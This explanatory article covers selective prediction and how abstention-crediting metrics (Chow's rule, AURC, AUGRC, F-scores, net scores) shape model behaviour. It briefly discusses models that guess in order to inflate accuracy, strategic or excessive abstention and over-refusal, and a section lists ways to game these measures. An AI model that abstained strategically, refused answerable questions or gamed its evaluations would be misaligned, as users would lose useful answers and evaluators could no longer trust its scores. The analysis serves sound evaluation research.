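# How metrics that give credit for abstaining shape what selective predictors and agents learn

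## When a predictor should abstain

Selective prediction is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that may abstain, or decline to answer, in some cases. A classifier may skip unclear medical scans, and a language model may reply "I don't know" to a question about an obscure date. Much of the older literature calls this classification with a reject option, and the idea goes back at least to the character-reading machines of the 1950s.

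Abstention is useful because a wrong answer often does more harm than a missing one. It also makes systems harder to compare, since a system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of them right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. It gave slightly more correct answers than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors.

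The researchers then told both models that errors would carry no penalty. GPT-5-mini now answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.2% correctly and 79.3% incorrectly. So nearly all of the original gap in errors came from how often each model answered, rather than what it could answer. GPT-5-mini had chosen fairly well when to abstain, though. When it almost always answered, its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9.

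Some evaluation metrics count an abstention as a failure, while others leave it out of the error count or give it partial credit. The optimal amount of abstaining therefore depends on the metric.

### Coverage and risk

A selective predictor consists of a predictor, which produces an answer for every case, and a selection rule, which decides which answers to release. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, in which the selection rule combines a confidence score with a threshold. The confidence score is a number used to rank the answers from surest to least sure. The system releases answers that score at or above the threshold and withholds the rest.

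Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases. Generalized risk is the number of wrong answers divided by all cases, including abstentions. In the first SimpleQA run, GPT-5-mini had a coverage of 36.8%, a selective risk of about 57% and a generalized risk of 20.8%. The two risk figures count the same wrong answers, but either one alone would give a reader quite a different picture of the model.

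A made-up example helps distinguish these. Suppose a system faces 100 questions in five groups of 20. Its probability of answering correctly is 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in the five groups, and its confidence score ranks them in that order. The table gives the expected outcome as the system answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about.

| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
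|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 40 | 35 | 5 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 60 | 47 | 13 | 21.7% | 13% |
| 80 | 55 | 25 | 31.3% | 25% |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 43% | 43% |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows the effect of abstaining on more questions. Withholding the 20 least sure answers removes 18 expected errors and loses 2 correct answers. Withholding the next 20 removes 12 errors and loses 8 correct answers, and the 20 after that remove 8 and lose 12. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies the theory of rejection to quantum measurement, describes the same pattern in general terms, with rejection reducing error most at first and bringing diminishing returns afterwards. This pattern depends on the system ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. If it withheld answers at random, its selective risk would stay at 43% however few questions it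 answered.

The right row of the table depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and a scoring rule has to express that comparison as a number.

### Chow's rule

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading worn or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions, and the best machine minimizes the expected loss. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and the resulting decision rule is known as Chow's rule.

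In its simplest modern form, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points (the error penalty) and an abstention earns 0. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is correct. Answering then has the expected score

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Abstaining scores zero for certain, so answering pays when (1 + λ)p − λ is above zero, which is to say when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

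The right-hand side is the abstention threshold, t. A penalty of 1 puts it at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. To get a given threshold, an evaluator sets the penalty λ to t / (1 − t). With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. Plain accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, which is the core of Kalai and colleagues' argument that accuracy-based benchmarks encourage models to make things up.

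An evaluator can produce the same incentive without taking points away, by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Answering then has an expected score of p and abstaining scores t, so the system should answer when p exceeds t, as before. Kalai and colleagues convert this scale to the earlier one by subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t. A correct answer stays at 1, an abstention drops to 0 and a wrong answer becomes −t / (1 − t), which is −λ. Since this only shifts and stretches the scale, it can't change which behaviour is best or how two systems compare. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is p − t.

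The rule gives these expected totals for the 100 questions. In the last column, each abstention scores 0.75, which corresponds to a penalty of 3.

| Questions answered | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 | Abstention reward 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 20 | 19 | 18 | 16 | **10** | 79 |
| 40 | 35 | 30 | **20** | −10 | **80** |
| 60 | 47 | **34** | 8 | −70 | 77 |
| 80 | 55 | 30 | −20 | −170 | 70 |
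| 100 | **57** | 14 | −72 | −330 | 57 |

As the penalty rises, the best number of answers falls from 100 to 20, even though the system's knowledge hasn't changed. At λ = 1, a system that stops after 40 questions over-abstains, forgoing 4 points by declining 20 questions that it would answer well enough to raise its score. The top row is the always-abstain baseline, the score of a system that never answers, which is 0 on one scale and 75 on the other. The two scales are equivalent, but a score of 75 out of 100 for never answering is likely to mislead anyone who doesn't know the baseline.

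The threshold applies to each question separately, so a system can exceed it on average and still answer questions it should abstain on. Suppose λ = 3, which makes the threshold 75%, and a system answers 60 questions and gets 78% of them right. Its score is positive, but it would score higher if it stopped after 40, because it gets only 60% of the last 20 right.

Some designers would rather not set a penalty, perhaps because the harm of an error and the burden of a rejection are measured in different units. They can instead set a ceiling on selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of strategy solves both of these problems and the one with a set penalty. The strategy ranks cases by expected loss, answers those below a cut-off, and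 randomly answers those exactly at the cut-off with a suitable probability. In the example, a 15% ceiling on selective risk lets the system answer the surest 40 questions plus, on average, 4 of the next 20. Each of those 4 has a 40% chance of being wrong, but the surer answers keep the average within the ceiling. A 15% ceiling on selective risk is therefore much looser than a 15% limit on the chance of error for each question.

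The theory doesn't determine the value of λ. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit. Somebody has to judge the harm in each setting, and much of the disagreement between metrics comes from differences in that judgement.

### Calibration

Chow's rule requires p, but a real system has only an estimate of it. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. In the standard comparison, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, a weather forecaster is calibrated if, for every percentage chance of rain they give, it rains on about that percentage of those days. Engineers can often improve calibration after training. Terven and colleagues, for example, used 500 question-and-answer pairs with known results to fit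 a curve that converts a model's raw score into a probability. This kind of conversion normally changes the scores but keeps the answers in the same order, so it helps engineers set a threshold but doesn't improve a poor ranking.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, because those scores are inexact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies, so an estimation error matters only if it crosses the threshold. With a threshold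 of 0.8, confusing 0.88 with 0.96 is harmless because both are above it. With a threshold of 0.75, a system that estimates 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6 will answer when it should abstain. If it made this mistake on the third group in the example, it would answer 60 questions and score 8 points instead of 20.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. A system that assigned 0.57 to all 100 questions and got 57 right would be perfectly calibrated but useless for selection. At λ = 3 it would abstain on everything and score 0. At λ = 1 it would answer everything and score 14, compared with 34 for a system that can tell the groups apart.

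### Kinds of abstention

A low probability of being correct is only one reason to abstain. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, distinguishes three reasons. The query may be unanswerable because it is ambiguous, incomplete or asks for something nobody could know; the model may not be confident enough in its answer; or the answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. A model that declines for the last reason is following a policy and may well have the correct answer. Chow's rule does not cover such refusals, and a metric that counts them together with "I don't know" will overstate how often a model abstains out of uncertainty. Unanswerable queries raise a different scoring problem, because abstaining is then arguably the correct response and deserves full credit.

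Wen and colleagues use the word abstention broadly, for a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and conflicting conclusions. For scoring, it helps to separate abstention, which is an action, from uncertainty, which is a state of the system. An unsure model can still answer, perhaps reporting its confidence as "60% likely". A model can also abstain for reasons unrelated to how sure it is, a point made in the title of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025). For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to answer multiple-choice questions only when their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. A prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%.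 Of 20 reworded prompts, 13 pushed abstention above 80% at the 100% threshold. The wording is a likelier explanation for a difference that large than any change in what the model knew. Abstaining to improve a score or serve some other aim is called strategic abstention.

Deferral is abstention that passes the case to a person or another system. In another version of the same experiment, the models could output the number 5 instead of an answer to request help from an "oracle" model. The value of deferring depends on the helper. Suppose the helper is right with probability h and each consultation deducts c points. Deferring is then worth (1 + λ)h − λ − c, and the system should answer for itself only when p exceeds h − c / (1 + λ), provided that deferring beats plain abstention. If the helper is always right and consulting it deducts no points, the best policy is to ask every time. A scoring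 rule that gives every deferral the same fixed credit ignores both h and c.

### How a metric acts on a system

An evaluator can run a finished system, count its correct answers, errors and abstentions, and publish a score without changing the system. The incentives in Chow's rule matter once the score affects how the system behaves or whether anyone uses it.

An evaluator can change how often a model abstains by writing the scoring rule into the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, its coverage rose from 36.8% to 98.5% with no change to its weights.

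A metric also influences which systems developers keep. Kalai and colleagues note that developers optimize scores throughout the making of a model, including in their choice of data, architecture and algorithms. A team selecting between the two OpenAI models by SimpleQA accuracy would have picked o4-mini. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would have picked GPT-5-mini, which scores −4.8 per 100 questions to o4-mini's −56.2. A system that never answers would score 0, higher than either model.

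A metric shapes learning most directly when it is used as a training signal, usually through reinforcement learning. The model is then treated as a policy, which assigns probabilities to possible responses to each prompt. Training samples some responses and gives each a reward using a scoring rule. A policy gradient update then raises the probability of responses that scored above a baseline and lowers that of the others. Terven and colleagues use the average reward of the other responses to the same question as the baseline. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention earns 0, and four samples contain one correct answer, one wrong answer and two abstentions. The correct answer scores 2 points above its baseline, the wrong one 3.3 below, and each abstention 0.67 above, so the update makes abstaining on this question more likely. Most set-ups also subtract a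 small coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. This penalty is meant to stop the policy from learning strange behaviour that earns high reward.

Chow's rule identifies the best policy for a given set of payoffs, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a rational agent facing the payoffs from a learner trained on them by gradient updates. It proves that under some conditions the learner ends up abstaining on nearly everything.

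Finally, a metric can serve as a deployment gate, a condition that a system must meet before it is used. Traub and colleagues mention "maximum risk of 5%" as a typical working point. If that means selective risk, the system in the example can pass by answering the 20 questions it is most confident about and abstaining on the other 80. If it means generalized risk, the system can answer 40. A system that answers nothing has a generalized risk of zero, so it also passes unless the gate sets a minimum coverage.

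## Risk-coverage curves and the areas under them

A gate such as a 5% limit on risk applies to a system whose threshold is already set. Researchers who develop confidence scores usually don't know what threshold a future user will want, so they compare systems across all thresholds. Their main tool is the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage.

### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve, an evaluator has the system answer every case and sorts the answers from most to least confident. At each point in the list, the risk is the number of errors so far divided by the number of answers so far. In the running example of 100 questions, the risk is 5% at 20% coverage, 12.5% at 40%, 21.7% at 60%, 31.3% at 80% and 43% at 100%.

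For a predictor that gets 43% of its answers wrong, a random ranking would give a flat line at 43%, and a perfect ranking would keep the risk at zero up to 57% coverage. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) drew the real and ideal curves for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The network got about 29% of 10,000 test images wrong, but only about 6% of the half with the highest confidence scores. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have kept the risk at zero up to 71% coverage.

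Real risk-coverage curves don't always slope upwards. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows one for EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate image classifier whose selective risk never fell below 5% and rose again when it answered only the cases it was most confident about. The problem was the confidence score rather than the classifier, and Cattelan and Silva fixed it without retraining by rescaling the network's raw outputs and using the largest as the score. The classifier could then answer 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate.

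Someone who knows how the system will be used can read a single point off the curve. Risk at fixed coverage suits an organisation whose staff can review only so many cases. If they can review 40 of the 100 questions, the system must answer the other 60, at a risk of 21.7%. Coverage at fixed risk suits an organisation that has a limit on errors. Under the 15% ceiling, for example, the system could answer 44 questions.

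Some accuracy targets are out of reach however good the confidence score is. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking for this first. If a system is right on a share p of all cases and answers a share c, its selective accuracy can't exceed p/c, because a confidence score ranks answers without making any more of them correct. None of the eight small language models the paper tested on patient records ranked the right diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. Even a perfect confidence score that released 10% of those diagnoses would reach at most 46% accuracy. A hospital that wanted 50% would need a better model, a longer list of candidate diagnoses or a lower target.

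### Reducing the curve to one number

The failure-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the confidence score ranks the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The running example has 57 correct and 43 wrong answers, which make 2,451 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 1,910 pairs and ties in 311, so the AUROC is 0.84. A random ranking would give 0.5 and a perfect one would give 1.

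A system can have a high AUROC and still be nearly useless. In the rare-disease tests, Jiang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 for the confidence that one model, Qwen-32B, stated in its diagnoses, but too few of those diagnoses were correct for ranking them by confidence to help much.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, reflects both accuracy and ranking. It is the average selective risk over every possible coverage:

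AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where R_k is the selective risk when the system answers its k surest cases out of N. Lower is better. Franc and colleagues give it a practical reading: AURC is the selective risk a user should expect if they pick the coverage uniformly at random. For the running example it is 0.195.

Geifman and colleagues wanted to judge the confidence score separately from the classifier, so they subtracted the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers from the system's AURC. The difference is called excess AURC. For a system with error rate r, the perfect ranking has an AURC of approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). In the running example, the perfect ranking's exact AURC is 0.112, which leaves an excess of 0.084.

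| Measure | What it tells a reader | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at fixed coverage | Error rate among answers if the system must answer a given share | 21.7% at 60% coverage |
| Coverage at fixed risk | Share of cases the system can answer within an error limit | 44% at 15% risk |
| Failure-detection AUROC | How often a correct answer outranks a wrong one | 0.84 |
| AURC | Average error rate among answers, over all coverages | 0.195 |
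| Excess AURC | Part of AURC that a perfect ranking would remove | 0.084 |
| AUGRC (explained below) | Average share of all cases that end as released errors | 0.131 |

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC as the main measure for research on detecting errors. They argued that many methods for producing confidence scores also change the classifier, so a measure of ranking alone compares methods on different sets of mistakes.

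Because AURC combines accuracy and ranking, though, it can favor a model that is less useful to a particular user. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two hypothetical models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who can wait for good opportunities should use the 40% model, since its predictions are always right when its confidence is 0.6. Yet its AURC is about 0.23, worse than the 95% model's 0.05.

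Galil and colleagues also found a real case of crossing curves among 523 image classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But with its original confidence score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could never exceed 95% selective accuracy, while ViT-B/32-SAM did so at every coverage below 50%. The better model depends on the coverage, so comparing their AURCs isn't enough to choose between them.

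### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues object to averaging selective risk over thresholds. Selective risk is conditional on the system having released its answer, which makes it useful to a patient who has received a diagnosis. They argue that an average over thresholds should describe all the cases that enter the system, including those it might decline to answer.

A few confident errors can dominate AURC. If the answer with the highest confidence is wrong, it adds 1 to the first selective risk, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third and so on. An error at rank t of N adds (1/t + … + 1/N) / N to AURC. Among 100 answers, an error at rank 1 adds 0.052 and an error at rank 50 adds 0.007, about a seventh as much.

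A system can therefore have higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than another and still have a worse AURC. Suppose Systems A and B each give ten answers. A gets two wrong, its most confident and its least confident. B gets three wrong, the ones it ranks fourth, fifth and sixth by confidence. A has an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.5, while B has 70% and 0.43. Yet A's AURC is 0.30, which is worse than B's 0.26. A's most confident error accounts for 0.29 of its 0.30.

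Traub and colleagues found the same thing on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They compared the confidence score of a method called DeepGamblers with one based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with parts switched off at random. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and ranking but a worse AURC. Four confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused the first four peaks in its curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may have penalised DeepGamblers partly for flaws in the dataset.

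The proposed replacement is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It averages generalized risk, which is the number of errors released at a given threshold divided by the total number of cases, so each error counts in proportion to the number of thresholds at which the system would release it. Among 100 answers ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank 1 adds 0.010 and one at rank 50 adds 0.005.

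AUGRC has a simple formula in terms of accuracy (acc) and failure-detection AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2.

If we draw one case at random to set the threshold and a second to test against it, AUGRC is the probability that the second has a wrong answer and ranks above the first. Both answers are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and the second then ranks higher half the time. The first is right and the second wrong with probability acc × (1 − acc), and the second then ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC. AUGRC is therefore ½(1 − acc)² + acc × (1 − acc) × (1 − AUROC).

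For an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2² / 2 = 0.016 + 0.020 = 0.036. So if a user picked the coverage at random, an average of 3.6% of all cases would be released errors. That figure would be 2% with a perfect ranking and 10% with a random one. For Systems A and B the formula gives 0.10 and 0.165, so A scores better.

Traub and colleagues then compared the two areas on 6 image datasets and 13 confidence scores. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on 5 of the 6 datasets. The rankings were stable under both measures across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes. On BREEDS, a dataset of animals and objects, one variant of DeepGamblers moved from seventh place to second. But on the original test sets, without any shift in the data, the same score or tied group of scores came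 first under both measures on all 6 datasets.

The field's advice changed quickly, and three of the four people who had recommended AURC also worked on the case against it. Their argument is strong if AUROC is the right standard for a ranking, because AUGRC orders systems of equal accuracy as AUROC does. Accuracy is then a constant in the formula. But a user who releases only the surest answers may want confident errors to count heavily. If that user needs three answers, System B makes no errors and System A makes one, though A makes fewer errors from five answers upwards. AUGRC also fails to help the patient investor, since it ranks the 95% model (0.025) ahead of the 40% model (0.18).

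Researchers still widely report AURC. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, reports it with the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. That combination seems sensible because AURC averages risk over coverage levels, and the four points let a reader see which levels raise or lower the average.

### Estimating an area from a finite test set

A test set gives only an estimate of a system's AURC over all the cases it might meet. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) works out how good that estimate is, and shows that AURC is a weighted error rate. Each error has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases on which the system is no more confident than it is on that one. An error at the median of confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6. The weights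 average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with confident errors counted more and unconfident ones counted less.

A finite sample shows only roughly where a case falls in the full ranking, so an evaluator has to estimate the weights too. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, with a sample of n cases, the mean squared error of the weight for a case at quantile G is roughly G / (n(1 − G) + 1). With 128 cases, that is about 0.008 at the median and 0.43 at the 99th percentile. A small test set therefore gives the least accurate weight estimates for the errors that affect AURC most.

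The usual estimator of AURC is biased in small samples, but it approaches the true value as the sample grows. Zhou and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at the rate √(ln n / n), only slightly slower than for an ordinary average. In experiments with samples of 8 to 1,024 cases, it outperformed SELE, a simpler approximation that Franc and colleagues had proposed for training. SELE underestimated AURC, and doubling SELE tended to overestimate it. Zhou and colleagues also used the usual estimator as a training loss, and it appears in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026).

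Published areas can also differ because of how they are computed. When several answers have the same confidence score, their order in the data file can change the area, so *ShiftGuard* averages over random orders within each tied group. The spacing of the coverages also affects the area. In the running example, averaging only the five plotted points gives 0.227, whereas averaging all 100 coverages gives 0.195. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides its data into five parts and calibrates a model separately for each. It warns that one curve drawn from the pooled predictions can have an area quite different from the average of the five separate areas, because the confidence scores aren't on a common scale.

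Changing the range of coverages included in the area can reverse a finding. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a claim that one uncertainty signal from a language model's reasoning beat all the low-compute alternatives. The original work had not stated the coverage range it used for AURC, so the reproduction computed the area both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of maths problems, the claim held only for the shortened curve.

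### How a developer could game the measures

The next table shows two separate changes to the running example. In the third column, the developer makes the classifier get all 40 of the questions it is least sure about wrong, instead of getting 10 of them right. In the fourth, the developer keeps the original classifier and adds 100 easy questions, which it answers correctly and with the highest confidence.

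| Measure | Original | 10 answers spoiled | 100 easy questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 47% | 78.5% |
| Failure-detection AUROC | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Excess AURC | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.013 |
| AURC | 0.195 | 0.227 | 0.038 |
| AUGRC | 0.131 | 0.157 | 0.033 |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 21.7% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Coverage at 15% risk | 44% | 44% | 91% |

Making a classifier wrong on its least confident correct predictions improves AUROC and excess AURC, because the new errors sit at the bottom of the ranking, where they are easy to separate from correct answers. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 by relabelling its 300 least confident correct predictions as wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. AURC got worse, as it should have, going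 from 0.438 to 0.605 on their scale. AUGRC must get worse too, since an extra error can only raise the generalized risk. In the running example, the two single-point measures didn't change because all the new errors were below the threshold.

A training method can unintentionally reduce accuracy while improving the confidence score, and a paper that reports only AUROC will present the result as progress. Excess AURC doesn't solve the problem. Ding and colleagues criticise it for leaving out differences in accuracy, while Galil and colleagues criticise it for still depending on accuracy. Both criticisms are fair, because excess AURC changes when accuracy changes and can change in the wrong direction.

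Adding easy cases improves every measure in the table, although the system handles the original 100 questions as before. The only real defence is to keep the test set fixed or to report results separately for easy and hard cases. Jiang and colleagues separated theirs by how rare each patient's disease was. The small models got about 40% of the less rare cases right but at most 4.6% of the rarest, and a pooled figure would have hidden that difference.

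A developer can also choose which coverage to report after seeing the results. When two risk-coverage curves cross, each method has lower risk at some coverages, so the developer can report one that favors their method. Naming the coverage in advance prevents this. Reporting the area under the curve partly prevents it too, but the area can mislead a user who needs a particular coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes selection rules that do well between 50% and 70% coverage and badly at 80%. Such a rule can have a good area and still be the wrong choice for someone who needs 80%, as happened in one of the paper's experiments.

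Setting the threshold on the test data is a related trick. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its confidence score is pure noise. Its 20 "surest" answers will contain at most one error about 39% of the time, and the developer could then report a selective risk of 5% or less. Searching over many coverages makes a lucky result even more likely. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) builds such a search into a metric. The metric uses two confidence scores, each with its own threshold, and at each coverage takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves on the evaluation set. Adding the second score can never make the result worse, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on performance.

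Setting the threshold on a separate labelled dataset removes most of this bias, but not the effect of chance. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) point out in *When should we trust the annotation?* that a threshold that just meets the target on held-out data can miss it on new data, so they use a procedure that leaves a statistical margin. Unlabelled data can't replace labels here. Jiang and colleagues prove that two situations can have the same confidence scores and accuracy while a different scoring method selects better in each.

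### Areas and excessive deferral

All of these areas describe a predictor and its ranking before anyone has chosen a threshold. Suppose two hospitals use the system from the running example and pass withheld cases to a doctor. One lets the system answer 60 cases and the other 20. The AURC is 0.195 and the AUGRC is 0.131 at both hospitals, and they would be the same at a third hospital that deferred every case. With an error penalty of 1 and no credit for deferring, the first hospital would score 34 points, the second 18 and the third 0. Excessive deferral neither improves an area nor shows up in it, because the number of cases deferred doesn't enter the calculation.

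This also makes the areas awkward to use on a language model that generates its own "I don't know" responses. The evaluator needs an answer and a confidence score for every question, including those the model declined. GPT-5-mini's two SimpleQA runs give two points that could be used to sketch a curve, but they don't include a ranking of the answers within each run.

Averaging only over the coverages that a model reached rewards abstention. If the running example's system declined the 60 questions it was least confident about and the evaluator averaged over the other 40, its AURC would drop from 0.195 to 0.074, though its predictions would be no better. Galil and colleagues suggest computing the area over a limited range of coverages when the application dictates one. That is reasonable as long as the range is the same for every system and no system can shorten it by declining to answer.

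*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an area that does change with how often a model refuses. It replaces risk with a utility that includes a different penalty for each error and a 2-point penalty for refusing an answerable question. Because commercial models rarely expose a confidence score, it assigns a score of 1 to every answer and 0 to every refusal. Half of the 15,000 queries call for a refusal, and refusing one of these earns as much as a correct answer. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.82 on this test and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73, although GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right and Gemini got 62%. Gemini refused 92% of the queries that called for a refusal, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result therefore depends heavily on the credit for refusing and on how many queries call for a refusal.

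## Scores that give credit for abstaining

UtilityBench's ranking depended on how many points a refusal earned. Every benchmark that lets a model abstain has to decide how many points an abstention earns, though many do so through a formula without an explicit credit or penalty. The evaluator runs a model on N questions, counts the correct answers (C), wrong answers (W) and abstentions (A), and combines the counts into a score.

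The table covers five such scores. The fourth column gives the probability of being correct, p, above which one more answer improves the expected score.

| Score | Formula | Always-abstain baseline | One more answer helps if | Cheapest way to improve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | (C − λW) / N | 0 | p > λ / (1 + λ) | If the score is negative, answer nothing |
| Precision | C / (C + W) | Undefined | p > current precision | Answer only the surest question |
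| F-score | 2C / (N + C + W) | 0 | p > half the current F-score | Guess, if the model is weak |
| "Hallucination rate" (lower is better) | W / (W + A) | 0%, the best possible | Never | Answer nothing |
| Abstention recall | Unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions | 100%, the best possible | Never | Answer nothing |

### Net score and precision

The net score is the payoff from Chow's rule averaged over a test, so its threshold for answering is the same for every question and every model. SimpleQA proposed such a score without specifying the size of the penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) adopted it for a benchmark of hard factual questions with a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold at 50%.

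In the first round of AA-Omniscience, nearly every model had a negative net score and could have raised it to zero by answering nothing. A system that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could cut the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5. A model that answers everything and gets half of it right would then score 25 out of 100 instead of 0, while a system that always abstains would still score 0. But the change would also lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to one third, so a model would gain by answering even if it got three out of five questions wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and the rank of a system that always abstains is not much of a guide to that.

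Precision is 1 minus selective risk. One more answer changes the expected precision from C / (C + W) to (C + p) / (C + W + 1), which is higher only if p exceeds C / (C + W), the precision of the other answers. Dropping weak answers raises this threshold for the rest. In the running example, the system has a precision of 57% when it answers all 100 questions. Dropping the two groups below 57% leaves 60 answers and a precision of 78.3%. The group at 60% is now below the threshold, and dropping it raises precision to 87.5%. The group at 80% is then below the threshold too, and dropping it leaves the 20 answers most likely to be correct, with a precision of 95%. If one of the 20 were slightly more likely to be correct than the others, the best policy would be to answer only that question.

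### The F-score

An F-score is the harmonic mean of two quantities, which is low whenever either of them is low. The version for SimpleQA combines precision with accuracy, C / N. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, use the same formula for language-model agents that search Wikipedia, and call it reliability-aware F1, or RA-F1. Written out in counts, it is

F = 2 × precision × accuracy / (precision + accuracy) = 2C / (N + C + W).

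The F-score deals with the main weakness of precision. A system that answers one question out of 100 and gets it right has perfect precision but an F-score of about 0.02.

Giving one more answer that has probability p of being correct adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the F-score if p is greater than F/2. This threshold never exceeds 50%, because F can't exceed 1, and it is usually much lower on hard tests. A model whose best attainable F-score is 0.8 should abstain when it is less than 40% sure, while one whose best is 0.2 should abstain only when it is less than 10% sure. Under Chow's rule, these thresholds correspond to penalties of 0.67 and 0.11 points for a wrong answer.

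The F-score makes guessing more worthwhile for a model whose guesses are worse. This is hard to justify from a user's point of view, because a made-up date does the same harm however much the model knows about other things.

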